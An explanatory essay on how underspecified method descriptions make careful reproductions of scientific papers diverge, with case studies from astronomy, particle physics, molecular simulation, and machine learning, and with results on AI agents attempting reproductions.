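# Underspecification in Scientific Papers and Its Effect on Reproduction by Humans and AI Agents

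## What does it mean for a scientific paper to be underspecified?

A scientific paper is underspecified when its text does not settle a choice that affects the result. Papers describe methods in prose, mostly for readers with the same training as the authors. The prose usually leaves some decisions to whoever repeats the work, such as the units of a quantity, the rule for discarding bad observations, or the settings of a program, so two people can follow the same paper carefully and get different numbers.

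Suppose a paper on sleep contains this sentence: "We excluded reaction times more than two standard deviations from the mean and compared the two groups." (The standard deviation measures how spread out values are around their mean.) Of ten participants who slept normally, nine reacted in 400 milliseconds and one took 700. Ten others stayed awake all night, and each took 600. One reader calculates the mean and standard deviation over all twenty people. The cut-off is about 733 milliseconds, so the slow participant in the rested group stays in, and a sleepless night appears to slow reactions by 170 milliseconds. Another reader applies the rule within each group. The cut-off for the rested group is about 620 milliseconds, so the slow participant is excluded, and the difference becomes 200 milliseconds. Both procedures are sensible, and the sentence doesn't indicate which one the paper used.

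### Rerun, reimplementation and replication

People use "reproducing a paper" for several different activities, and a vague sentence in the paper affects some more than others. Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, first separate reproducibility studies, which use the original data, from replicability studies, which use new data. A *rerun* means executing the original code on the original data, which they call computational reproducibility. A *reimplementation* means rebuilding the analysis or simulation from the paper's description without the original code. They call this recreate reproducibility, though their category also includes the unusual case where the reproducer has the code but not the dataset. A *replication* tests the same claim with newly collected data.

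Reruns of a paper's original code also fail, often for reasons unrelated to the text. Dreber and Johannesson describe a 1986 attempt to reproduce 54 macroeconomics papers, in which the investigators obtained data and code for nine and reproduced the results of two. But code that does run settles every question the text left open, because a computer cannot execute an undecided step. The wording matters again in a replication, but new participants or samples would change the result anyway, so the effect of the wording is hard to isolate. Underspecification matters most in reimplementation, where the reproducer uses the same data but has only the paper's description in place of the code.

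Scientists do not use these three words consistently. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveyed the competing definitions and found no agreed set. One definition of "replication" is regenerating published results from the original code and data, which is a rerun. The US National Academies use "replicability" to mean consistent results across separate studies of the same question.

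### The admissible set

The idea of a choice that "affects the result" can be made more exact. Let P be a paper, together with whatever supporting material a reproducer may consult. Let C(P) be the set of implementations that are scientifically reasonable and fit the paper's description of its method. This is the *admissible set*, and each member of it is an admissible reproduction. Write y(c) for the result of implementation c. Then P is underspecified for a claim when y(c) varies over C(P) by more than the claim tolerates. For a numerical claim with tolerance τ, the condition is

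max y(c) − min y(c) > τ, taken over all c in C(P).

The sleep paper's admissible set has at least two members, with results of 170 and 200 milliseconds. Both results support the claim that losing sleep slows people down, so the missing detail doesn't matter for that claim. But only the second supports the claim that losing sleep slows people by 200 milliseconds, give or take five, so the paper is underspecified for this one. Whether a paper is underspecified therefore depends on the claim, and the same paper can give enough detail to reproduce its main finding but not its exact numbers.

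So an omitted detail is harmless if it does not change the result. The invented sentence does not specify which of the two standard formulas for the standard deviation to use (one divides by the number of observations, the other by one less), but in these data both formulas exclude the same person.

An implementation fits a paper if it follows the described method, even if it doesn't reproduce the published number. A reader who follows the text and gets 170 where the paper reports 200 still has an admissible reproduction. Requiring a match would limit the set to implementations that happen to agree with the published result, which would eliminate the problem of underspecification by definition.

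The word "reasonable" is harder to define and requires judgement from people who know the field. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of gaps in descriptions of machine-learning methods, offers a workable test. A description is not ready to implement if two competent implementers could make materially different choices about the core method, with no evidence for which one the authors intended. The test exempts routine engineering details and choices that the authors left open on purpose. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard to thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*, counting any choice that the public materials did not uniquely determine, and found at least one in eleven of them. Some of those choices might not have changed a result, so the count is best read as an upper limit on underspecification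 in the sense defined above.

*Specification noise*, a working term rather than a standard one, is the spread of y over C(P). In the sleep example, it is 30 milliseconds if the two readings are the only ones. The spread can be large in practice. Wang and colleagues ran twelve defensible analyses of one Milky Way study, and their estimates of the size of the same population of stars ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years).

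Specification noise is closely related to what Dreber and Johannesson call robustness reproducibility, which already has an established literature. A result has robustness reproducibility if it holds under other plausible analytical decisions on the same data. The fullest test of this is a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of those decisions. It may vary choices that the paper states clearly, because it tests whether the conclusion depends on them. Specification noise covers only the choices that the text left open, so a paper can have none and still report a fragile result.

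### Omission, ambiguity and inconsistency

Ma and colleagues sort defects in method descriptions into three kinds. They collected 163 real cases from reproducibility reports and the public issue pages where programmers ask authors about their code.

The most common kind of underspecification is omission, where a paper leaves out a necessary step or value. One of their cases concerns a graph attention network, a neural network that scores each neighbour of a data point and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The description goes straight from scores to weights, but the actual method first multiplies every negative score by 0.2. If two neighbours have scores of 0 and −5, the second gets a weight of under 1 per cent without the missing step and about 27 per cent with it. Readers can't tell from the description that a step is missing, because the shorter method is complete in itself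 and runs without errors.

An ambiguous detail is present but can be read in more than one way. Another paper in the collection defined a score as ‖T‖ without explaining the double bars, which can stand for the number of elements in a set or for the length of a vector. If T consists of the numbers 3 and 4, the first reading gives 2 and the second gives 5. The author later confirmed that the bars meant the number of elements.

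An inconsistency is a pair of statements that both look definite but cannot both be right. The audit by Wang and colleagues lists a paper on how satellite constellations threaten space telescopes, in which one telescope's orbital altitude appears as 650 kilometres in one place and 700 in another. This example is an illustration rather than an established error, because the altitude was among the values they had to recover, and they caution that some entries may come from faulty text extraction and need checking against the originals. A paper can also conflict with its released code, for instance when the two define different quantities for a model to optimise. A reader can notice a contradiction by comparing the two passages, but an omission can go unnoticed by everyone, including the paper's authors.

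### Other reasons why results differ

Reproductions disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with gaps in the text, and it is easy to blame the wrong one.

Many programs use random numbers, so the same code with the same settings gives slightly different output each time. This variation occurs within a single implementation c, whereas specification noise is variation between implementations. If c uses random numbers, y(c) should stand for an average over many runs. Running the code more times gives a more precise estimate of that average, but it can't show which c the authors had in mind.

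An error in a paper is also different from underspecification. Suppose the sleep paper plainly stated that the analysis applied a limit of two standard deviations within each group, when it actually used three. Every careful reader would get 200 milliseconds instead of the reported 170. The admissible reproductions would agree with one another but not with the paper's result, because the description of the method is clear but wrong.

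A reproducer makes a mistake when their implementation falls outside C(P). Someone who throws out every reaction time above 500 milliseconds has ignored the sentence, not interpreted it in an unusual way. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a choice that looks acceptable to a newcomer may be one that any specialist would rule out.

The word also has another meaning in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply it to training pipelines that can yield many equally accurate models. This is a property of the training procedure rather than a gap in a paper, so even a fully documented pipeline can have it.

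### Why papers leave details out

Papers leave out details partly because journals limit space and authors use it for what is new. Wang and colleagues point out that choices about filtering, calibration and how to handle uncertainty are rarely novel, even though a wrong choice has consequences. Astronomers learn to make these choices through training and convention, so a sentence that looks incomplete to an outsider may be enough for another astronomer.

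Authors most need to satisfy reviewers, who must be persuaded by the work but seldom have to repeat it. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap between what satisfies a reviewer and what is needed to reproduce the work. They compared 8,921 expert-written requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers with the papers' text. The papers fully specified 45.4 per cent of all the requirements and 37.3 per cent of those about writing code. These figures count missing details whether or not they change a result, but they suggest that a paper can pass review with more than half of the requirements for reproducing it not fully specified.

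Authors sometimes hold things back deliberately. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at the laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) quotes a member of the laboratory that invented it, who said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Rivalry was part of the reason. Some scientists answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing more.

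Secrecy was only part of the problem, because the laboratories that succeeded often could not have listed what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of the wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. People who had visited a working laboratory mounted the capacitor close to the electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but had no way of showing the wire's length, and people working from it put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance (its resistance to a change in current) stopped the laser from working.

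*Tacit knowledge* is skill or judgement that practitioners use but do not, or cannot, fully write down. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote of things "that we know but cannot tell". Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person and not on paper. The first is concealed knowledge, which covers trade secrets and details cut for space. The second is mismatched salience, where the author does not realise that the reader needs telling and the reader does not know what to ask. The third is knowledge that people can show but not put into words, such as how much grease to leave on a thread. The fourth is habits whose importance even the expert has not recognised. The fifth is abilities, such as speaking grammatically, that people exercise without knowing how.

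A longer methods section can include details that were cut for space, and perhaps details the author chose to withhold, but it cannot include details the author never noticed.

### Reproduction by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, run code and work through many steps; the software around the model is its scaffold. Researchers now test agents on reproduction benchmarks, which are standard collections of published papers to reproduce, with a rule for scoring the results. Some benchmarks supply the original code and so test whether agents can rerun it. Underspecification can distort the results of benchmarks that withhold the code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the original data and a description of the methods for 48 social-science papers, all of which people had already verified as reproducible. Depending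 on the system, 75 to 91 per cent of the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. The researchers also ran two of the systems three times on 20 of the papers. In 25 to 32 per cent of the matched comparisons between runs, the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors, the usual margin for a 95 per cent confidence interval. Not all of these differences are random variation, because an agent writes new code on every run and may fill the same gap differently each time. Repeated runs therefore mix chance, specification noise and mistakes.

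## How can careful reproductions of one paper give different numbers?

Repeated runs by an AI agent can't show which decision changed the result. Wang and colleagues instead listed choices that they thought the text of *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way* (Rix, Chandra and colleagues, 2022) left open, fixed the options for each in advance, and ran all twelve combinations. Each analysis measured the size of an ancient group of stars around the centre of the Galaxy, which the paper gives as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (kpc).

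### Parallax and the zero-point correction

Rix and colleagues searched about two million giant stars in the direction of the Galactic centre for the oldest ones. Old stars tend to be metal-poor, which in astronomy means they contain few elements heavier than helium. For the size estimate, the researchers used stars with a metallicity below −1.5. The scale is logarithmic, so these stars have less than about a thirtieth of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements.

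The distances came from Gaia, a European Space Agency satellite that measures parallax. As the Earth goes round the Sun, a nearby star seems to shift slightly against more distant objects, and the shift is smaller for stars that are further away. Gaia measures it in milliarcseconds (mas), each of which is one 3.6-millionth of a degree. If ϖ is the parallax in milliarcseconds and d is the distance in kiloparsecs, then

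d = 1/ϖ.

A parallax of 0.122 mas therefore means a distance of about 8.2 kpc, which is roughly how far away the Galactic centre is.

Gaia's published parallaxes are slightly too small on average. Lindegren, Bastian and colleagues (2020), in *Gaia Early Data Release 3*, measured the error with quasars, which are so distant that their true parallax is effectively zero. The median quasar in the catalogue had a parallax of −0.017 mas. Part of the difficulty is that Gaia has two telescopes pointing in different directions, and its own observations can't distinguish certain changes in the angle between them from a shift in every parallax.

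Rix and colleagues adopted a parallax correction of 0.02 mas. This hardly changes the distance to a nearby star: a parallax of 1 mas becomes 1.02 mas, and the distance falls from 1 kpc to 0.98 kpc. But for a more distant star, a parallax of 0.122 mas becomes 0.142 mas, and the distance falls from about 8.2 kpc to 7.0 kpc.

The reader also has to know which way to apply the correction. Rix and colleagues give the value without a sign and cite Lindegren and colleagues, who define the zero point as the amount to *subtract* from a parallax. Since the bias is negative, subtracting it means adding 0.02. Subtracting 0.02 instead would place the same star at 9.8 kpc. A reader who doesn't already know the convention has to look it up in the cited paper.

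### Twelve versions of one analysis

Individual distances were too uncertain for Rix and colleagues to measure the group's size directly. The typical metal-poor star had a parallax only about five times its uncertainty, and about 1 per cent of the whole sample had negative parallaxes, which don't correspond to any distance. The researchers therefore worked with the parallaxes themselves. They assumed that the stars form a round cloud centred on the Galactic centre, with a density that falls off as a Gaussian (a bell curve):

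ρ(R) ∝ exp(−R²/2σ²).

Here R is the distance from the Galactic centre and σ is the width of the cloud. In any one direction, the model predicts the relative number of stars at each parallax:

n(ϖ) ∝ ϖ⁻⁴ ρ(R).

The factor ϖ⁻⁴ is there because a small step in parallax covers far more space at large distances than at small ones. The researchers then found that a σ of about 2.7 kpc made the observed parallaxes most probable.

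Wang and colleagues first had AI agents reproduce the paper several times. Every run confirmed the main finding, that metal-poor stars cluster around the Galactic centre, but the numbers did not match. The first discrepancy was in the sample, where the stated selection gave nearly 30,000 metal-poor stars but the published analysis used 18,000 to 20,000. They could not find the reason, but suggest an unstated subsample, extra quality cuts, the removal of duplicates, or a different version of the data.

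The counts in the original paper also vary. Rix and colleagues report about 18,000 stars in the abstract and about 20,000 in the summary. For a looser definition of metal-poor, they report almost 100,000 in the results and about 70,000 in the summary. They also describe the full sample at several stages, from 2.1 million objects in the initial search to 1.25 million with data good enough to calculate an orbit, and the number of metal-poor stars depends on the stage. The orbit calculation required a parallax more than five times its uncertainty. The typical metal-poor star is right at that limit, so applying the same rule to the size estimate would remove about half of the metal-poor stars. Rix and colleagues designed their model to cope with poor and even negative parallaxes, which suggests that they kept the stars below the limit, but they don't say so.

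In the controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues varied three things. They used three definitions of the stellar sample. They either kept the whole region of sky or masked out a strip within 5 degrees of the Galactic plane, where dust hides many stars. They also either added 0.02 mas to the parallaxes or left them unchanged. This made 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses, or paths, and they fixed all 12 before any ran.

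All twelve paths ran successfully and gave σ between 2.16 and 3.53 kpc. One path, which used a particular sample definition, the zero-point correction and no mask, gave about 2.70 kpc.

The correction affects σ because the model fixes the centre of the cloud at a known distance. Without the correction, every star looks too far away. A star at the Galactic centre, 8.2 kpc from the Sun, appears at 9.8 kpc, while a star on the near side, at 7 kpc, appears almost exactly at the centre. Omitting the correction therefore moves some stars away from the centre and others towards it, and whether σ goes up or down depends on how many of the sampled stars are on each side.

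At any value in this range, the stars form a compact group in the inner Galaxy, so the paper's main conclusion holds. Rix and colleagues also checked their value against a map of the sky. At the distance of the Galactic centre, 2.7 kpc spans 18 degrees, which looked plausible to them. The two ends of the range would span about 15 and 23 degrees, and a visual check against a patchy, dust-covered map may not rule out either. But the choice of value matters to an astronomer who wants the density of stars at the centre. For a fixed number of stars, the central density of a Gaussian cloud is proportional to 1/σ³, so the smallest estimate implies a density more than four times that of the largest.

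### Why a matching number is weak evidence

The path that gave 2.70 kpc may not be the one that Rix and colleagues followed, because one of the twelve results was likely to match the published value anyway. If twelve results were evenly spaced between 2.16 and 3.53 kpc, they would be about 0.12 kpc apart, and any number in that range would be within about 0.06 kpc of one of them. The published value is itself only approximate and has no error bar. Two departures from the original method can also cancel out, for instance if the wrong sample raises the estimate and the wrong mask lowers it.

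The mask is a reason to doubt this match. Rix and colleagues wrote that they modelled the parallaxes "in the central regions less affected by dust", without defining those regions. The obvious reading is that they left out the dusty strip along the Galactic plane, in which case the matching path contradicts the paper, because it included the strip. But they may have considered the sample restricted enough already, which would make the path admissible. They report that dust had hidden almost all stars within about 700 parsecs of the plane in the inner Galaxy, which corresponds to 5 degrees at the distance of the Galactic centre.

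Wang and colleagues did not use the published value to choose paths or decide when to stop, and the models had no access to it while generating the paths. But the researchers already knew the value, because they had compared their first runs with it, and they found the three choices they varied by investigating the mismatch. The experiment may therefore favour choices with large effects, and its range isn't a neutral sample of everything a reader might do differently.

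### Which of the twelve paths does the paper allow?

Wang and colleagues count the zero-point treatment among the choices that Rix and colleagues' paper did not fully specify. I think the paper is clearer than that.

Just before presenting the parallaxes, Rix and colleagues write that "it matters that we apply a Gaia parallax zero-point correction", and give its value. Two paragraphs later, in the same subsection, they fit their model to those parallaxes without mentioning the correction again, but nothing suggests that they removed it. A careful reader would rule out the six paths that ignore the correction.

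According to Wang and colleagues, the agents read the value of 0.02 mas and carried out the fit, but did not recognise that the value had to govern the fit until the twelve results showed how much the correction mattered. Wang and colleagues accept that the paper already contained the decisive information, and describe the failure as one of connecting information rather than finding it. An uncorrected analysis is therefore better classed as a mistake by the reproducer than as an admissible reproduction.

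Removing the six paths that omit the correction should change the estimate of specification noise, but by an unknown amount. Wang and colleagues give a range only for all twelve paths together, so 2.16 to 3.53 kpc can't be used as the range for the six that apply the correction. Those six still disagree somewhat, because only one of them recovered the published value, as did none of the uncorrected paths. If the paper also requires a mask, only three of the tested paths are admissible, and none of those three recovered the published value.

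The twelve paths also leave out some reasonable options that the paper allows. A reader could define "less affected by dust" with a map of dust levels, or with a cut at some latitude other than 5 degrees. The full range across the twelve paths may therefore be too narrow, or it may be too wide because it includes analyses that the paper rules out.

Rix and colleagues did not explain why they used one constant correction for every star. Lindegren and colleagues found that the bias varies with a star's brightness, colour and position on the sky. They offered tentative formulas for it, to be used "at the researcher's discretion", and said that a definitive recipe wasn't possible. The average bias also depends on the method used to measure it. Wang, Yuan and Huang (2022), in *A spatially dependent correction of Gaia EDR3 parallax zero-point offset*, compared Gaia with 0.3 million giant stars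 of known distance and found an average of about −0.028 mas for the main type of Gaia measurement. Correcting a catalogue parallax of 0.122 mas by that amount gives a distance of 6.7 kpc, whereas the quasar value of 0.017 mas gives 7.2 kpc. Astronomers are still refining the correction. Ding, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Gaia DR3 Parallax Zero-point*, combined a global formula with local adjustments, and *Gaia parallax bias via spherical harmonics* (2026) offers a different map based on about a million quasars.

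The original paper clearly states 0.02, so these alternatives do not add to its specification noise. They matter for judging whether its result is robust and for deciding what to do with new data. The median quasar parallax was −0.029 mas in Gaia's second data release and −0.017 mas in the third, so a correction for one release does not carry over to the next. The fourth release came out on 2 December 2026 and draws on 66 months of observations, according to the Observatoire de Paris in *Gaia DR4* (2026). Someone repeating the study with the new catalogue would need to know why 0.02 was suitable, as well as the number itself.

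### Thirteen papers from *Nature*

Wang and colleagues audited thirteen *Nature* papers and found undetermined choices in eleven. Agents went through each paper in two rounds, using a different language model each time. An agent then reconciled the two records, and a human expert reviewed every remaining item.

Several of the gaps they list are clearly choices that could change a number. One paper, on light from a very distant galaxy, does not specify how the researchers implemented sigma-clipping, the kind of exclusion rule that produced two answers in the sleep example. Another, on star formation near the Sun, uses a model of the Milky Way's gravity without identifying the variant. A third, by Sylos Labini and Galoppo, reports that galaxies are unevenly distributed on enormous scales. According to the audit, it does not give the number of angular bins or the boundaries of the distance bins.

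Wang and colleagues did not measure how much these gaps could change the results, although they did so for the Milky Way study. They meant to choose only papers whose main conclusions astronomers broadly accept, so that a failed reproduction wouldn't just reflect a scientific dispute. The third example doesn't meet that standard, because *The local galaxy distribution does not violate the cosmological principle* (2026) examined the same galaxy survey and reached the opposite conclusion.

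Other entries in the audit are weaker when checked against the original papers. *A resonant sextuplet of sub-Neptunes transiting the bright star HD 110067* by Luque, Osborn and colleagues (2023), for example, describes six planets around a single star. The audit lists two periods for the outermost planet. The first, 54.7433 days, is a prediction that assumes the planet's period is exactly four-thirds of its neighbour's, and the second, 54.76992 days, comes from fitting the observations. The audit notes that the gap is 133 times the error bar, but the two periods don't conflict, and the audit itself partly explains the difference. It also lists a contradiction over whether the telescope recorded the star every 120 seconds or every 20, but Luque and colleagues explain in their methods that a 20-second version of the data became available later.

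Some entries reflect how the agents read the papers. One concerns how to interpret a simulation size of "1,0243", which is almost certainly 1,024³ with the superscript lost when software extracted the text. Another reports a parameter missing from an equation and recommends extracting the text again with a different tool. In other entries, the two rounds labeled a value differently, or one round had access to only part of the article. Wang and colleagues stress that none of the items is a claim of error. The table lists observations for all thirteen papers, including the two they judged sufficiently complete, so an entry is not necessarily a confirmed ambiguity.

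They also acknowledge that the classification is partly interpretive and that another team might code the same papers differently. The count of eleven is therefore reasonable evidence that gaps are common in this small group of papers, but a poor estimate of how often they occur in astronomy, let alone in other sciences.

The study is itself hard to reproduce. Its September 2026 text leaves the names and versions of the language models, their settings and the number of runs "to be completed at submission". Wang and colleagues say a reproducibility package contains these details, but the package's address is also a placeholder. Without the model names, a reader can't tell whether a leading model or an outdated one failed to connect the correction with the fit.

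## Which omitted computational details change results?

Rix and colleagues gave the size of the Gaia correction, but readers have to find its sign in a paper they cited. In other fields, a reader may have to work out which quantity a graph shows, how the authors configured a program, or what their code did at a step the paper never mentions. Many of these details turn out not to matter, but others have changed results by anything from a fraction of a per cent to a factor of a hundred million.

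### Definitions and units

Physicists searching for dark matter test for hypothetical low-mass particles such as axions and dark photons. An experiment that finds nothing still limits how strongly such a particle could interact with ordinary matter, for each mass it might have. Papers usually publish this limit as a curve on a graph, without a table of numbers. The coupling constant g measures the strength of the interaction, but a paper may instead plot g², g²/4π or the particle's lifetime.

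Suppose an experiment rules out every g above 10⁻⁸. On a graph of g², this limit appears at 10⁻¹⁶. A reader who reads the graph correctly but records 10⁻¹⁶ as g makes the limit a hundred million times too strong. Taking the square root once gives the correct limit, but taking it twice gives 10⁻⁴, which is ten thousand times too weak. On a graph of g²/4π, the limit appears at about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸, and a reader who takes the square root but forgets the 4π gets 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is too strong by a factor of 3.5.

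*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes an AI system built to help maintain AxionLimits, a collection of more than 600 limits that depends mostly on one volunteer. In an early version, a language model and a separate conversion program could both convert units. For one paper that plots the square of the electron coupling, the system sometimes took the square root twice and sometimes not at all. Yuan and Ramanathan report an error of about eight orders of magnitude in both cases, although taking the root twice should give an error of only half as many orders of magnitude as omitting it. When only the conversion program took the root, the result came within about 10 per cent of the reference curve.

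Lifetimes are more awkward, because they turn the graph upside down. The lifetime τ of an axion of mass m that decays into two photons is

τ = 64π/(g²m³),

in the units particle physicists use. A stronger coupling means a shorter lifetime, so the experiment excludes everything above a curve of couplings but everything below a curve of lifetimes. The mass also changes the shape. A flat line on a lifetime graph becomes a sloping line on a graph of g.

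An error of a factor of two is harder to spot than one of eight powers of ten. Some papers give the axion's coupling to the neutron as a pure number, and others give it per gigaelectronvolt (GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The usual conversion multiplies by twice the neutron's mass of 0.939 GeV, so 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV becomes 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. But the AxionLimits file for one result, from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, needs multiplying by the mass without the factor of two. Applying the usual rule to that file doubles the answer, an error at the limit of what Yuan and Ramanathan's scoring would detect, because they count values within a factor of two as agreeing.

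In most of these cases the axis label or an equation identifies the quantity, so a misreading is the reader's mistake. But notation can be ambiguous. The symbol ε describes dark photons in some papers and a different hypothetical particle in others, so it could refer to either if a paper doesn't define it. A paper may also contain several limits without making clear which is its main result. In one case the AI agent chose an optimised limit where the human curator had chosen a conservative one from the same paper. When Yuan and Ramanathan ran the agent twice on 100 papers, the two curves for a typical paper differed by only about 1 per cent. The two largest changes in accuracy came from choosing a different physical scenario or a different rescaling, rather than from poor tracing.

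### Numerical settings

A simulation needs many settings that have nothing to do with the theory behind it. *Round Robin Study* (Schappals, Mecklenfeld and colleagues, 2017) tested how much results vary when different people simulate the same thing. Five research groups used eight programs to complete 24 tasks, calculating the density and energy of four simple liquids (ethane, propane, n-butane and iso-butane). Each task specified a force field, a set of formulas and parameters for the forces within and between molecules. Everyone was supposed to be calculating the properties of the same model, so it didn't matter how well the force field described the real liquid.

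The groups worked separately and sent their results to a coordinator, who told them only which of their numbers looked like outliers. The first results differed greatly. Most of the large differences came from input errors or miscommunication. A recurring problem was that programs use different formulas for the forces inside a molecule.

An unstated angle convention can change the shape of a simulated molecule such as butane. Butane is a chain of four carbon atoms and is most stable when stretched out. The study includes three formulas for the energy of twisting this chain. The stretched shape has a twist angle of 0 degrees in one formula and 180 degrees in the other two. With the study's parameters, the first formula gives the stretched shape an energy of zero. If a user enters its angle as 180 degrees by mistake, the energy becomes about eight times the typical thermal energy at room temperature,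 and the folded shape gets zero instead. The simulated molecules would then curl up. Schappals and colleagues do not report that any group made this mistake, but a list of parameters would not reveal it.

The groups stopped making corrections after about six months. The table gives the largest deviation from the average of all results at 41 megapascals. One force field had fixed bond lengths, and the other allowed bonds to stretch.

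| Liquid | Density, fixed bonds | Density, stretching bonds | Energy, fixed bonds | Energy, stretching bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethane | ±0.2% | ±4.9% | ±0.2% | ±1.4% |
| Propane | ±0.2% | ±3.6% | ±0.2% | ±1.1% |
| n-Butane | ±0.4% | ±2.2% | ±1.6% | ±9.7% |
| Iso-butane | ±0.6% | ±1.0% | ±1.0% | ±4.4% |

The random error of a single density result was usually 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, so chance cannot explain most of the spread. Even groups using the same program did not always agree within their error bars. Schappals and colleagues suspected the stretching bonds, the only difference between the two force fields, but did not find out why they would have such a large effect. Changing the time step, the interval at which a program recalculates the forces, had no systematic effect.

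The groups agreed beforehand on how to treat forces between distant molecules, which could otherwise have caused large differences in their results. Programs save time by ignoring the forces between molecules that are further apart than some cut-off distance. These forces are weak but numerous, and mostly attractive, so programs usually add an estimate of their total, known as a long-range correction. For ethane at 298 kelvin (25 °C) and the study's usual cut-off of 14 ångströms (1.4 nanometres), the standard formula gives a correction of about 0.3 kilojoules per mole, or nearly 3 per cent of the energy. Leaving it out would change the energy by more than ten times the spread the groups reported for ethane with fixed bonds. The correction is roughly proportional to the inverse cube of the cut-off, so it would be nearly three times as large at 10 ångströms. A paper that gives a cut-off without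 mentioning the correction therefore omits a detail that can change the results.

These spreads don't measure specification noise alone, because they include software bugs and mistakes as well as legitimate choices, such as the method each program used to hold the pressure steady. They are also smaller than they might have been. The coordinator's feedback, which someone working alone from a published paper would not have, removed most of the gross errors. Schappals and colleagues also excluded two commercial programs that gave very poor results early on, and one program's energies, which they knew to be wrong but could not correct in time.

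### A step that the paper left out

Two groups of theorists disagreed for seven years over a simulation of water. Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) traces the dispute to a step that one group's paper did not describe. Both groups studied water that stays liquid far below its usual freezing point. In 2009 Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found that this water could take the form of two separate liquids, one denser than the other. David Chandler and his student David Limmer, at Berkeley, used the same model of the water molecule, called ST2, and found only one liquid. In their 2011 paper *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition*, Limmer and Chandler argued that the supposed second liquid was really ice.

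At first the groups worked together, exchanging fixed arrangements of molecules to check that they were using the same model and parameters. This test could not show whether either program moved the molecules correctly. The cooperation ended in 2012, when the Princeton group published new results before the two sides had agreed on an explanation.

The Berkeley researchers thought that Princeton's simulations were too short and that the second liquid in them was water that had not finished freezing. The Princeton group made its code three or four times faster, ran longer simulations, repeated the calculation with half a dozen methods, and still found two liquids. Chandler (2014) replied in *Illusions of phase coexistence* that the group's latest data did not justify its claim.

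By then Jeremy Palmer, a researcher in the Princeton group, had publicly suggested that the Berkeley code contained a bug. His group first asked for the code in late 2013 but did not get it. After Chandler's 2014 critique, the Princeton researchers released their own code, hoping Berkeley would do the same. Limmer later said he had been willing to share the code but had no time to prepare it for outsiders. In early 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts were "freely available upon request". The Princeton group requested them, appealed to the journal's editors, and finally received a working version. Palmer took about a week to identify three or four places where a bug might be, and by the summer he and his colleagues had found it.

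The Berkeley program used short bursts of simulated motion to generate new arrangements of the molecules, then accepted or rejected each one. Every burst needs starting velocities, and the usual method draws them at random from the distribution that physics predicts for the chosen temperature. The Berkeley program instead picked pairs of molecules and swapped the velocities of their atoms. But ST2 molecules are rigid, and velocities that preserve the shape of one molecule would distort another that points in a different direction. Palmer and his colleagues found that the molecules' rotation and movement through space no longer corresponded to the same temperature, and that the molecules behaved as if they were tens of degrees hotter than the temperature set in the program.

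That was enough to change the result, because the two liquids exist separately only below a critical temperature, which other simulations of ST2 put at roughly 237 to 246 kelvin. Limmer and Chandler ran their simulation at 235 kelvin, so even an extra 20 degrees would have put the water well above the critical temperature.

*The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition* (2018), a conference abstract, describes the deciding test. The original Berkeley code reproduced the published result of one liquid, and the same code with the error corrected gave two. This is much stronger evidence than another independent simulation would have been, because only the disputed step changed. Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues published the finding in April 2018, a year after Chandler's death. Limmer still defends the original work and argues that a simulation does not have to set its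 starting velocities in one particular way. He is right in principle, since other methods can also produce the correct distribution, but the abstract reports that the Berkeley code failed three consistency checks.

Palmer told Physics Today that nobody could have reproduced the algorithm from the Berkeley paper. A careful reader would probably have chosen velocities in the standard way and found two liquids, as the Princeton group did. The omission mattered because it hid an error. If the paper had mentioned the velocity swap, the Princeton group could have tested it in 2011. Instead, the two groups spent much of the argument on differences they could both see, such as simulation length.

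### Software defaults and evaluation settings

In machine learning, a result can depend on the settings of the program that scores it. Researchers have long judged machine translation by its BLEU score, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with one written by a person. The score depends on what counts as a word. If both translations contain "state-of-the-art", a program that treats the phrase as a single word finds one match, while a program that splits it at the hyphens and counts them too finds seven. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that common ways of calculating the score differed by up to 1.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Papers often did not report which one they had used. Post's remedy was a shared program that prepares the text in a standard way and prints its settings with the score.

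Unreported settings can also mislead readers about why a method works. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) studied two methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers generally regarded PPO as better than its predecessor, TRPO. But the PPO code included several adjustments, such as rescaling the rewards, that were not part of the central algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues found that these adjustments accounted for most of PPO's advantage. Someone who reimplemented only the algorithm in the main text would have lost most of the improvement.

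Tests of AI agents involve even more settings. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The two reports had used different scaffolds, and one was the official scaffold, which had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable.

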